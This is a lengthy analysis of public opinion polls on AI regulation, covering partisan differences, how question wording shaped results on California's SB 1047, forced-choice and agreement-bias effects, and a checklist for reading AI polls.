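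Some polls that people cite as support for regulation asked about something else. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress. In a May 2026 poll (Fox News, 2026), 80% thought AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans. Someone could give all these answers and still expect companies to take most of the responsibility. In the same May poll, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for dealing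 with AI regulation, and 51% said the same of the federal government.

Nearly all of these polls date from Donald Trump's second term, and Republicans are less hostile to regulation when a Republican is president. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports a Pew survey from 2024, under Joe Biden, in which 58% thought the government would not go far enough in regulating AI and 21% thought it would go too far. Bevan, however, describes these answers as judgements of what the government had already done. The figures are not far from Demand Progress's 68% and 21%.

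### How much comes from naming an industry

Demand Progress compared an abstract word, "business", with a particular technology. Some of the change in Republicans' answers may therefore come from naming something concrete, as happened with food and car safety in 2012. YouGov's survey helps show how much. It asked each of 1,116 adult citizens about a random selection from 45 industries, and 683 of them judged AI.

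| Industry | More regulation | Less regulation | Democrats wanting more | Republicans wanting more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 79% | 5% | 86% | 77% |
| Social media | 69% | 5% | 76% | 61% |
| Health insurance | 65% | 13% | 76% | 57% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 65% | 6% | 70% | 65% |
| Cryptocurrency | 60% | 7% | 73% | 58% |
| Firearms | 57% | 14% | 81% | 38% |
| Oil and gas | 56% | 12% | 74% | 40% |
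| Pornography | 55% | 13% | 48% | 69% |

For every industry in YouGov's results, more people wanted additional regulation than wanted less. Even on firearms, 38% of Republicans wanted more and 29% wanted less. People seem to distrust regulation less when a pollster names almost any specific industry, so support for regulating AI is partly an example of this wider pattern.

AI is still an extreme case. Only 53% wanted more regulation of the "technology" industry, 26 points fewer than for AI. 59% wanted AI to be "much more" regulated, compared with 44% for cryptocurrency, the next highest. The parties were nine points apart on AI, but 34 apart on oil and gas and 43 on firearms. Only about 170 Republicans judged each industry, so small differences between industries in the Republican results mean little.

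### Rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI oversight means rules for developers of the most capable models, such as testing, disclosure and review before release. Demand Progress next asked voters how to decide whether an advanced model is safe to release. Voters chose minimum national safety standards over letting developers decide for themselves by 86% to 7%, and Republicans did so by 82% to 9%.

The two results can be compared directly because the same people had just answered the general question. Support was 18 points higher for the standards than for more AI regulation in general, and 20 points higher among Republicans. At least a third of the people who feared too much AI regulation must have chosen the standards anyway. The old gap between general and specific answers also appears in opinion on AI, but both answers now favor regulation. The alternative in the specific question was also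 easy to reject, since most voters had already said they did not trust the companies.

Another pollster found similar support for a rule with a stated drawback. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. On the general question, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI.

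In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a Washington organisation that favours AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about reviewing and testing advanced models. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows less lopsided results.

| What AIPI asked about | For | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing on safety review, instead of on helping companies move quickly | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
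| A formal review before wide release, instead of companies testing their own models | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required review, instead of voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal review process, after arguments for and against | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Safety standards set by government, instead of by companies | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Government safety testing, after arguments for and against | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

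Between 12% and 18% of respondents were unsure on each question. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that the choice between required and voluntary review was a current policy issue because Trump had signed an order on 2 June asking developers to submit models for review voluntarily. Republicans preferred required review by 62% to 24%.

None of these rules got more support than regulating AI in general. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans told AIPI that the industry needs regulatory guardrails. Across all the polls, support runs from 66% to 79% for regulating AI in general, or up to 91% if Quinnipiac's question about guardrails is included, and from 59% to 86% for particular rules. The ranges overlap so much that neither kind of question reliably gets more support.

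Some groups were much less supportive of AIPI's rules. Among people aged 18 to 34, 44% supported the formal review process and 35% opposed it, compared with 74% and 12% of those 65 and over. Black voters were evenly divided over who should set safety standards, with 41% choosing government and 40% companies. Yet young adults do support regulating AI in general. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of those under 30 said the government had done too little, at least as high a share as in any older group. AIPI surveyed only 215 people under 35, recruited online, and the two surveys used different age brackets, so the contrast could come from the samples. It might also mean that young people want something other than government review of models before release.

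Other polls suggest support for more demanding institutions. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a poll by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and the Harris Poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds favour both a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities in both parties supported five proposals in Congress, even after hearing the case against them.

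### Proposals without majority support

Support for rules does not generally extend to stopping AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concludes, from a September poll, that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so most people with that concern still did not choose to stop development.

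General attitudes most clearly fail to predict support for specific AI policies in a survey of elected officials in US counties, towns and other local governments. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 officials in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in 2023. The survey asked whether the government should regulate AI, and then whether particular federal policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. Each official judged five of 15 policies, so only about a third of the sample judged each one.

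Most officials backed stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers at risk from automation (76%), and regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%). Smaller majorities supported stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55%) and bias audits of hiring systems (52%). But 58% opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and 24% supported it. Wage subsidies for workers whose pay falls and a ban on police use of facial recognition also had more opponents than supporters.

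Two of the three failures would have the government pay people and are hardly rules for AI. The third was an outright ban, which fits the wider public's reluctance to stop development. Linking a policy to AI does not make it popular, and a poll whose specific questions were all about safety tests would not have shown this.

### Republican officials and the general question

On the general question, the share of local officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. Biden was president during both, so the 2023 result is evidence that most Republicans in at least one group wanted AI regulation under a Democratic president too.

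Support for the specific policies did not change significantly between the two years. Officials may have held firmer views on particular policies, while the general idea of regulating AI came to mean something different once people had heard of ChatGPT. But far fewer officials judged each policy than answered the general question, so Hatz and colleagues could have missed moderate changes. They also questioned different officials each year, so they could not tell whether any individual changed their mind.

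Republican officials remained less supportive of AI regulation in general than Democrats. Hatz and colleagues scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and estimated the difference between the parties after allowing for factors such as age and education. The gap was about 0.7 points on the general question, 0.6 on regulation to make AI systems safe and fair, and 0.8 on bias audits in hiring. They found no significant difference on data privacy. The parties disagreed most about taxes and welfare, with a gap of 1.7 on universal basic income. The gap on the general question was about as large as on most specific rules, which suggests that the word "regulation" did not especially put Republicans off.

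### Distrust of the regulator

Much of the old suspicion of government persists as doubt about its ability to regulate AI. In January 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had a great deal or some confidence. The confident share was 39% in 2023, according to *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026). Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which a majority (57%) was confident.

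These answers depend heavily on who is president. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share of adults with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively: all adults | 62% | 67% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: all adults | 59% | 59% |

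After Trump returned to office, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party more doubtful of the government's ability to regulate AI. The parties often trade places like this on general questions about government. But this doubt did not turn people against regulation. Democrats were the most doubtful group in Pew's February 2026 survey and the most likely to tell Annenberg that summer that the government had done too little. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least half of Democrats would have held both views.

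People can consistently want rules and doubt that the present government will write good ones, but the doubt could affect which rules they accept. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. In January 2026 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, found that 72% were worried about AI laws that could make it a crime to criticise officials (FIRE, 2026). A rule that gave officials control over what AI systems may say could therefore lose support that a rule requiring safety tests would keep.

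### Opinion outside the United States

Not every country shares the American combination of alarm about AI and support for regulating it. Social Europe reports on a survey by the polling company Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know.

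*Social Europe* concludes that people in these countries want rules rather than bans, but it gives no percentages for regulation. The article also argues for strict rules, so it is weak evidence of how much Europeans want them. The large share of people undecided about AI suggests that answers to general questions about it would be less stable there. Polls in continental Europe cannot show whether distrust of regulation carries over to AI unless they also ask about regulating business.

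### Why AI might escape the general distrust

One possible reason is that there is so little AI regulation to dislike. Congress had passed no law regulating AI by October 2026, as 蕃新聞 notes, whereas most businesses already deal with many rules. Someone who thinks that business has too many rules and AI too few may be describing that difference. This is untested because none of these polls described a given amount of regulation and asked whether it was enough. The lack of AI rules can't be the whole explanation, since 65% also wanted more regulation of pharmaceuticals, which the government already regulates heavily.

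A second possibility is that AI makes people think of very large companies, which Pew's respondents in 2012 were keener to regulate than small ones. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The University of Southern California asked about data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. In that survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of big technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation. However, Pew found slightly more doubt about the government regulating AI than about companies developing it responsibly, so people don't want regulation simply because they trust the government more. Dislike of the companies also doesn't explain why YouGov found much more support for regulating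 AI than for regulating technology.

People may also expect more harm from AI than from other products. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers. In Annenberg's survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, 61% children's safety online and 58% jobs. But only 39% expected a negative effect on the country overall, so at least 29% of adults thought the government had done too little without expecting AI to be bad for the country. Heavy users of AI were evenly divided over its effects but still said "too little" by 63% to 6%. Navigator found that 57% of people who love AI want more regulation of it. Fear probably raises support for rules, but many people who want them also like the technology.

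Finally, "regulating AI" may bring different things to mind than "regulating business". On Zaller and Feldman's theory, people would oppose business regulation if it reminded them of paperwork and support AI regulation if it reminded them of scams or lost jobs. Party leaders may also have given voters fewer cues about AI, leaving Republicans freer to depart from their usual view. Both ideas are plausible, but these surveys don't test either directly. A pollster could test the first by asking people after each general question what had come to mind, and checking whether Republicans who mentioned paperwork for business mentioned something else for AI.

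## How wording changes the result of an AI poll

In August 2024, two polls taken four days apart each measured support for the same AI bill among about 1,000 Californians. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found 65% in favour, and the California Chamber of Commerce found 28%. The two organisations had described the bill very differently.

### California's Senate Bill 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) to prevent disasters involving the most capable AI models. The version lawmakers passed later that month, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against unauthorised access, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol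 with tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The bill also required developers to have yearly independent audits from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue them. It protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models. The July and early August polls were about earlier drafts, which proposed a regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

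AIPI, which supports AI regulation, first polled on the bill in July (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024) and polled again in early August. The Chamber, which opposed the bill, hired the firm Bold Decision, and Rosenblatt (2024) reported the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. After critics objected to AIPI's polls, it wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI, and reported the answers in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. A co-sponsor of the bill also commissioned a national poll from YouGov, and Economic Security Project Action announced the result in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

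| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% | – | – |
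| AIPI with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Three of the questions show how much the descriptions varied.

| | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce | AIPI with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests and makes developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions | Creates an agency to decide how companies can develop AI, and makes small startups risk fines of tens of millions of dollars if they don't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats" | Requires safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, creates a state board, and lets the attorney general sue |
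| Case for | Powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons | None | Powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons |
| Case against | Harms innovation, creates red tape, drives companies away and hits small developers hardest | Drives companies, investment and jobs away | Concentrates power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI |
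| Argument read last | Against | Against | For |

The Chamber's description was misleading about startups. The $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any known model, according to The American Prospect. The Chamber told the magazine that it took its question directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. AIPI's July description was more favorable to the bill, since it mentioned the safety tests but not the new regulator.

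Most of the 37-point gap between the two August polls probably came from the questionnaires. The gap is too large to be sampling error, since the polls' margins of error were about five and three points. The samples did differ, because AIPI interviewed voters and the Chamber interviewed people likely to vote in November. But the joint poll with Ball also interviewed likely voters, and its result was close to AIPI's earlier ones.

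Nobody randomly assigned Californians to the different versions, so the polls can't show which words mattered most. Mentioning a new regulator and legal action probably wasn't enough to turn people against the bill, because the joint question mentioned a state board and lawsuits and still found 62% support. The same is probably true of warnings that companies would leave and small developers would suffer, since AIPI's July question included both. Of the three questions, only the Chamber's left out the case for the bill and any mention of safety. It also presented the fines on startups as a fact instead of an opponent's claim. In the question just before, the Chamber had told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

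The joint poll is the best single measure of opinion on the bill, because a sceptic helped to write it. Support weakened during the interview. When the poll gave more arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When it listed prominent people and groups on each side, with their reasons, the figures were 48% and 33%. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill at the start, and 50% agreed more with its supporters on this last question. The later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the bill, so the change of question may explain part of the fall.

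According to the announcement, 80% of voters in YouGov's national poll wanted Newsom to sign the bill. That figure is hard to compare with other polls because the announcement does not print the question and the bill would not have governed most of these voters. When AIPI asked Californians in July whether he should sign, 52% said yes, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure.

Support in AIPI's own polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% later that month. But opposition also rose between the first two polls, from 20% to 25%, as the unsure share halved. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July and 72% in early August.

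### One-sided descriptions

Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen parts of a sample get different versions of a question. YouGov ran one in Britain about the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty on which few people have strong views. One group read that the UK should leave the convention so that it could better control who enters the country, and 38% agreed. Another read that the UK should remain so that everyone could enjoy legal protection of their rights, and 21% disagreed. On a neutral question, 20% favoured leaving. Net support for leaving (the share who wanted to leave minus the share who wanted to stay) was −3 points on the first version and −40 on the second.

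One-sided information also changes opinion on AI regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI use.

Even a neutral description can change the result. In *Putting Things in Context*, Chung, Trollip and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,053 American adults about unfamiliar subjects, giving them a neutral, positive or negative description, or none. Without a description, 28% supported regulating blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. Support was 41% with the neutral description, 40% with the positive one and 37% with the negative one. Opposition hardly changed, because the additional supporters would otherwise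 have been unsure. For plant-based meat, however, the negative description raised opposition from 25% to 32%.

A poll that explains an AI rule may therefore find more support than one that only names it. The Chamber's result suggests that a hostile enough description reduces support, but no poll asked Californians about SB 1047 without describing it, so there is no baseline for measuring the effect of either side's wording.

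Earlier questions may affect answers to general questions more than answers to specific ones. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, review two experiments, on abortion and on driving standards, in which pollsters varied the order of a general and a specific question. Answers to the specific question were the same either way, but answers to the general one changed. If polls on AI follow this pattern, asking about safety tests first could change how many people say they want more AI regulation, while asking the general question first would barely affect support for the tests.

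### Labels and stated aims

Different names for similar policies can produce very different results. *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1988) analysed experiments in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. In 1985, 65% said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 20% said so of "welfare". Rasinski, like Zaller and Feldman, attributes the gap to the different things the words bring to mind, such as people in need or wasteful programmes. The two phrases may also cover different policies.

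Such a large effect is unusual. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, found that the gap over welfare averaged 44 points across 15 surveys. For six of the other ten topics tested, the wording changed the result by an average of four points or less. Replacing "the military, armaments and defense" with "national defense", for example, made almost no difference.

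Some of the larger effects came from wording that implied an outcome. In 1985, 46% wanted more spending on "solving the problems of the big cities", but only 21% wanted more on "assistance to big cities". Similarly, in AIPI's July survey, safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities" had 74% support and 5% opposition, while a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance had 53% support and 13% opposition. An aim and an institution are different proposals, so wording may explain only part of that gap.

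Education doesn't reliably make people less sensitive to a question's wording. In 1984, 75% of college-educated respondents wanted more spending on fighting crime when the question mentioned "halting the rising crime rate" or reducing crime, but 54% did when it mentioned "law enforcement". Among people who had only finished high school, the figures were 69% and 65%.

No poll described here randomly varied the term used for AI rules. Quinnipiac's 91% for "guardrails" was the highest figure on any general question about AI. Asking half a sample about "guardrails" and the other half about "government regulation" would show how much of that support depends on the word.

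### Forced choices

Some pollsters make people choose between two policies, each with a reason attached. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research, reports a March 2026 poll that asked 6,594 people what the government's priority should be in managing AI. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits. The other was to give American companies incentives to outcompete the world, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Respondents chose to help workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure, and Trump voters chose the same option by 50% to 24%.

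*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank sceptical of regulation, argues that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies, although technology that raises productivity can benefit both. This is a fair criticism. Someone who wanted both policies, or neither, could say so only by choosing "not sure". The 58% shows which of the two packages people preferred, but not how many would support a limit on profits by itself.

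ITIF's claim that Blue Rose primed people with talk of a "rigged" economy is weaker. Blue Rose asked about a rigged system in a different survey, in December 2025, and offered the opposite view as an alternative. ITIF is right that the firm was also testing political messages. The last slide of its results shows which videos increased support for Democrats.

The options a poll offers can shape answers even when none of them is loaded. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked people what they most wanted in a job. When respondents had to choose from a list of five options, 59% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When they answered in their own words, 21% gave a comparable answer, and nearly 60% of answers were not on the list.

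In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled voters using forced-choice questions. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison would give, because the result doesn't depend on one unattractive alternative. But it doesn't show whether voters would prefer the standards to policies AIPI didn't list.

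### Rival values

A question can also bring in a value that competes with safety. In its January 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, the free-speech group FIRE found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about people's everyday use of AI. The same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating human-made expression that uses AI, so at least 44% must have held both concerns.

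These answers don't show that people who fear AI also fear AI regulation in general, because FIRE's question was about what people express using AI. Someone could worry about censorship and still want safety tests for models. Three of the five possible answers counted as concern, and only 35% were "very" or "extremely" concerned about regulation of expression, compared with 41% for everyday use. FIRE also found that 92% thought it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI, but the question involved no trade-off.

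A single verb can make a rule sound like a threat to freedom. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. When Rugg asked one group whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 75% said it should not, but only 54% of another group said it should forbid them. The effect doesn't always appear. In a 1989 experiment about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid the speech and 35% would not allow it. A pollster could run the same test on AI by asking half a sample whether the government should "forbid" the release of untested models and the other half whether it should "allow" it.

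### Agreement bias

Schuman and Presser measured agreement bias by comparing answers to two opposite statements about crime. Sixty percent of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. Only 43% disagreed that social conditions are more to blame, although the two answers express the same view.

Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, examined a statement that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. In 1974, 47% agreed with it, but 33% chose that view when the question listed the alternatives. In 1982 the figures were 38% and 24%. The format changed the level of support by about 14 points in both years, but both versions showed support falling by about 9 points.

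Agreement bias may also have affected the survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues, which asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the government should regulate AI. The 74% agreement in 2023 may be somewhat too high. The bias is a less likely explanation for the rise from 56% the year before, since it should have affected both years. The bias can also be small. When YouGov asked Britons whether they agreed or disagreed that their government was doing too little for Ukraine, 24% agreed. When it offered "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little".

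### People who are not sure

In a June 2026 poll of registered voters that The Center Square (2026) commissioned from Noble Predictive Insights, 45% said there was too little government regulation of AI, 23% said about the right amount, 13% said too much and 18% were not sure. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey that summer, 68% said the government had done too little and only 1% were unsure.

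Unsure voters account for part of the 23-point difference. Among people with an opinion, 56% in Noble's poll chose "too little", compared with 69% in Annenberg's. The rest could come from the questions or the samples, since Noble interviewed registered voters and Annenberg interviewed adults in general. The results for young people also differ. In Noble's poll, 37% of those under 30 said "too little", against 55% of people over 65, while in Annenberg's the figures were 74% and 70%.

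Only 37% of Republicans in Noble's poll chose "too little", which also qualifies the finding that most Republicans want more AI regulation. Some of the other 63% were unsure, so they weren't all content with the present rules or in favor of fewer.

As in the 1987 study that Zaller and Feldman used, the number of people who say they have no opinion depends on whether the question invites them to. In 1974, 7% said they didn't know when asked whether courts treated criminals too harshly or not harshly enough. Adding "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" raised this to 29%. Schuman and Scott found that the balance of opinion among everyone else didn't change significantly. If "not sure" had been the only difference between the Noble and Annenberg polls, their results should also have matched once the unsure were left out.

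People will even give opinions on laws they almost certainly haven't heard of. Kalton and Schuman cite experiments in which 30% of respondents gave a view of obscure proposed laws, but 10% or fewer did so when the question offered a "no opinion" answer. In AIPI's July survey, 38% were unsure how state legislators should vote on SB 1047. But when respondents were asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" answer listed, virtually everyone chose one of the three, and 60% said "just right". Many of them probably had no settled view of the bill.

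Offering a middle option can similarly raise the share of neutral answers, by 10 to 49 points in experiments that Kalton and Schuman review. The Chamber offered "neutral" instead of "not sure", so the 26% who chose it may include both people who had weighed the bill and people who knew nothing about it.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Two polls of Americans in 2025 produced very different results. Pew found that 50% of people were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. Ipsos found that 42% thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 41% thought the reverse. Pew asked about feelings towards AI in general, while Ipsos asked about products and services that use it, so both results could be accurate.

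The newsletter Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults that October and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools. About 64% had considered only AI's effects on individuals, and 62% of them agreed that the benefits were greater. Of the 36% who had considered its effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

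Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. But it did not randomly assign people to think about society, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention lost jobs or surveillance. Its overall result (50% agreed and 20% disagreed) was also much more favourable than Ipsos's.

Blue Rose's results show a similar contrast. On one question, 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. On another, about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. ITIF calls the first result the firm's most balanced finding, but which result to use depends on whether the reader wants to know what people think of the technology or of its social effects.

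Someone who wants "more regulation of AI" may be thinking of a chatbot for children or a faked video, whereas SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A poll that asks a general question can therefore find majority support for regulation without showing that people want the rules in any particular bill.

### How firm the answers are

Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, four months apart, give one measure of firmness: the correlation between people's earlier and later answers to four questions.

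| Question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How often people use AI | 0.66 |
| Expected effect of AI on the United States | 0.64 |
| How much people have heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Support for new data centres nearby | 0.55 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. If each answer combines a lasting attitude with random variation, and the random part is equally large both times, the correlation is the share of the differences between people that comes from lasting attitudes. For the expected effect of AI, that share would be 64%. This calculation treats real changes of mind as random variation.

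The figure is easier to picture for a question with two answers. If a share *p* of people choose one of the answers each time and the correlation is *r*, the share who repeat their answer is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With an even split and a correlation of 0.6, that is 80%, compared with 50% if people answered at random. One person in five would change their answer in four months, even though the totals stayed the same.

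Annenberg's questions had more than two possible answers, so this is only a rough guide. The figure for AI's expected effect covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people interviewed twice. It apparently excludes those who were unsure, whose views are probably the least firm. Only two of the four questions asked for opinions, and neither was about regulation.

A correlation also can't show whether everyone has moved in the same direction. Opposition to nearby data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, but this would not have lowered the correlation if everyone had shifted equally. People who give a stable answer to one wording may also answer another wording differently. The gap between answers about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" lasted for 20 years.

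### A checklist for reading an AI poll

- Read the full question and the ones before it. If the pollster hasn't published them, don't rely on the exact percentage.
- Check whether the question gives reasons for only one side, or states a disputed claim as a fact.
- Find out whether people could say "not sure". When comparing polls, work out the percentages among those who gave an opinion as well.
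- If the question offers two choices, consider whether someone could reasonably want both or neither.
- Look for what "AI" refers to, such as chatbots, all AI products or only the most expensive models.
- Compare changes over time only between polls that used the same wording and similar samples.
- Find out who paid for the poll, and look for one by the other side. Give more weight to results that hold under both sides' wording.

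## Surveys that make people weigh costs and arguments

Most specific questions about AI rules describe a protection without mentioning any drawbacks, as most of KFF's questions about the Affordable Care Act did. A common objection is that support would fall if people had to give something up or hear the other side. Researchers have tested this in several ways, from single questions that mention a drawback to events where people discuss a policy in small groups.

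### Questions that state a cost

In a 2025 survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on American technological competitiveness, Gallup asked people to choose between two priorities for the government. One was to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", with the stated drawback "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". The other was "developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible", with the drawback "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security". Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, compared with 79% of both Republicans and independents.

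The choice was easier than it looks, because slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly, and 64% of adults told AP-NORC in 2026 that it was developing too fast. The word "maintain" implies that the rules already exist, so people who were content with the present situation could choose them too. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that optimism about AI's effect on jobs and the economy had fallen when Gallup and SCSP surveyed Americans again in June 2026, so there is little reason to think that people had become keener on fast development.

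People find it harder to accept falling behind other countries. In the 2025 survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% wanted both that lead and the safety rules. In March 2025 the polling firm Change Research made 2,299 registered voters choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a similar result from a later survey, with majorities across party lines. Most voters in the March survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so their preference for stricter rules didn't come from indifference to the competition.

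Pollsters can also test support for a policy by offering an alternative. The AI Policy Institute did this in its June 2026 poll, and included the counterargument with each choice. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. Voters' choices were consistent across the three questions, with standards first, a ban second and no rules last.

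In the same poll, 57% supported banning local data centres, but support fell to 38% when the AI Policy Institute offered AI standards as an alternative. Only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. Some people who back a drastic measure in a yes-or-no question may just want the government to do something.

The clearest sign that a concrete drawback can shrink a majority comes from Britain. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a 2026 report by Daniel Stone, draws on a December 2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults. On several policies, people chose between a protective option and one with a promised benefit.

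| Protective option | Competing benefit | Protective | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the use of copyrighted and public data for training AI | UK competitiveness | 70% | 17% |
| Restrict children's use of AI tools | Preparing children for a digital world | 67% | 23% |
| Oppose a national digital identity scheme | Easier identification online | 51% | 35% |
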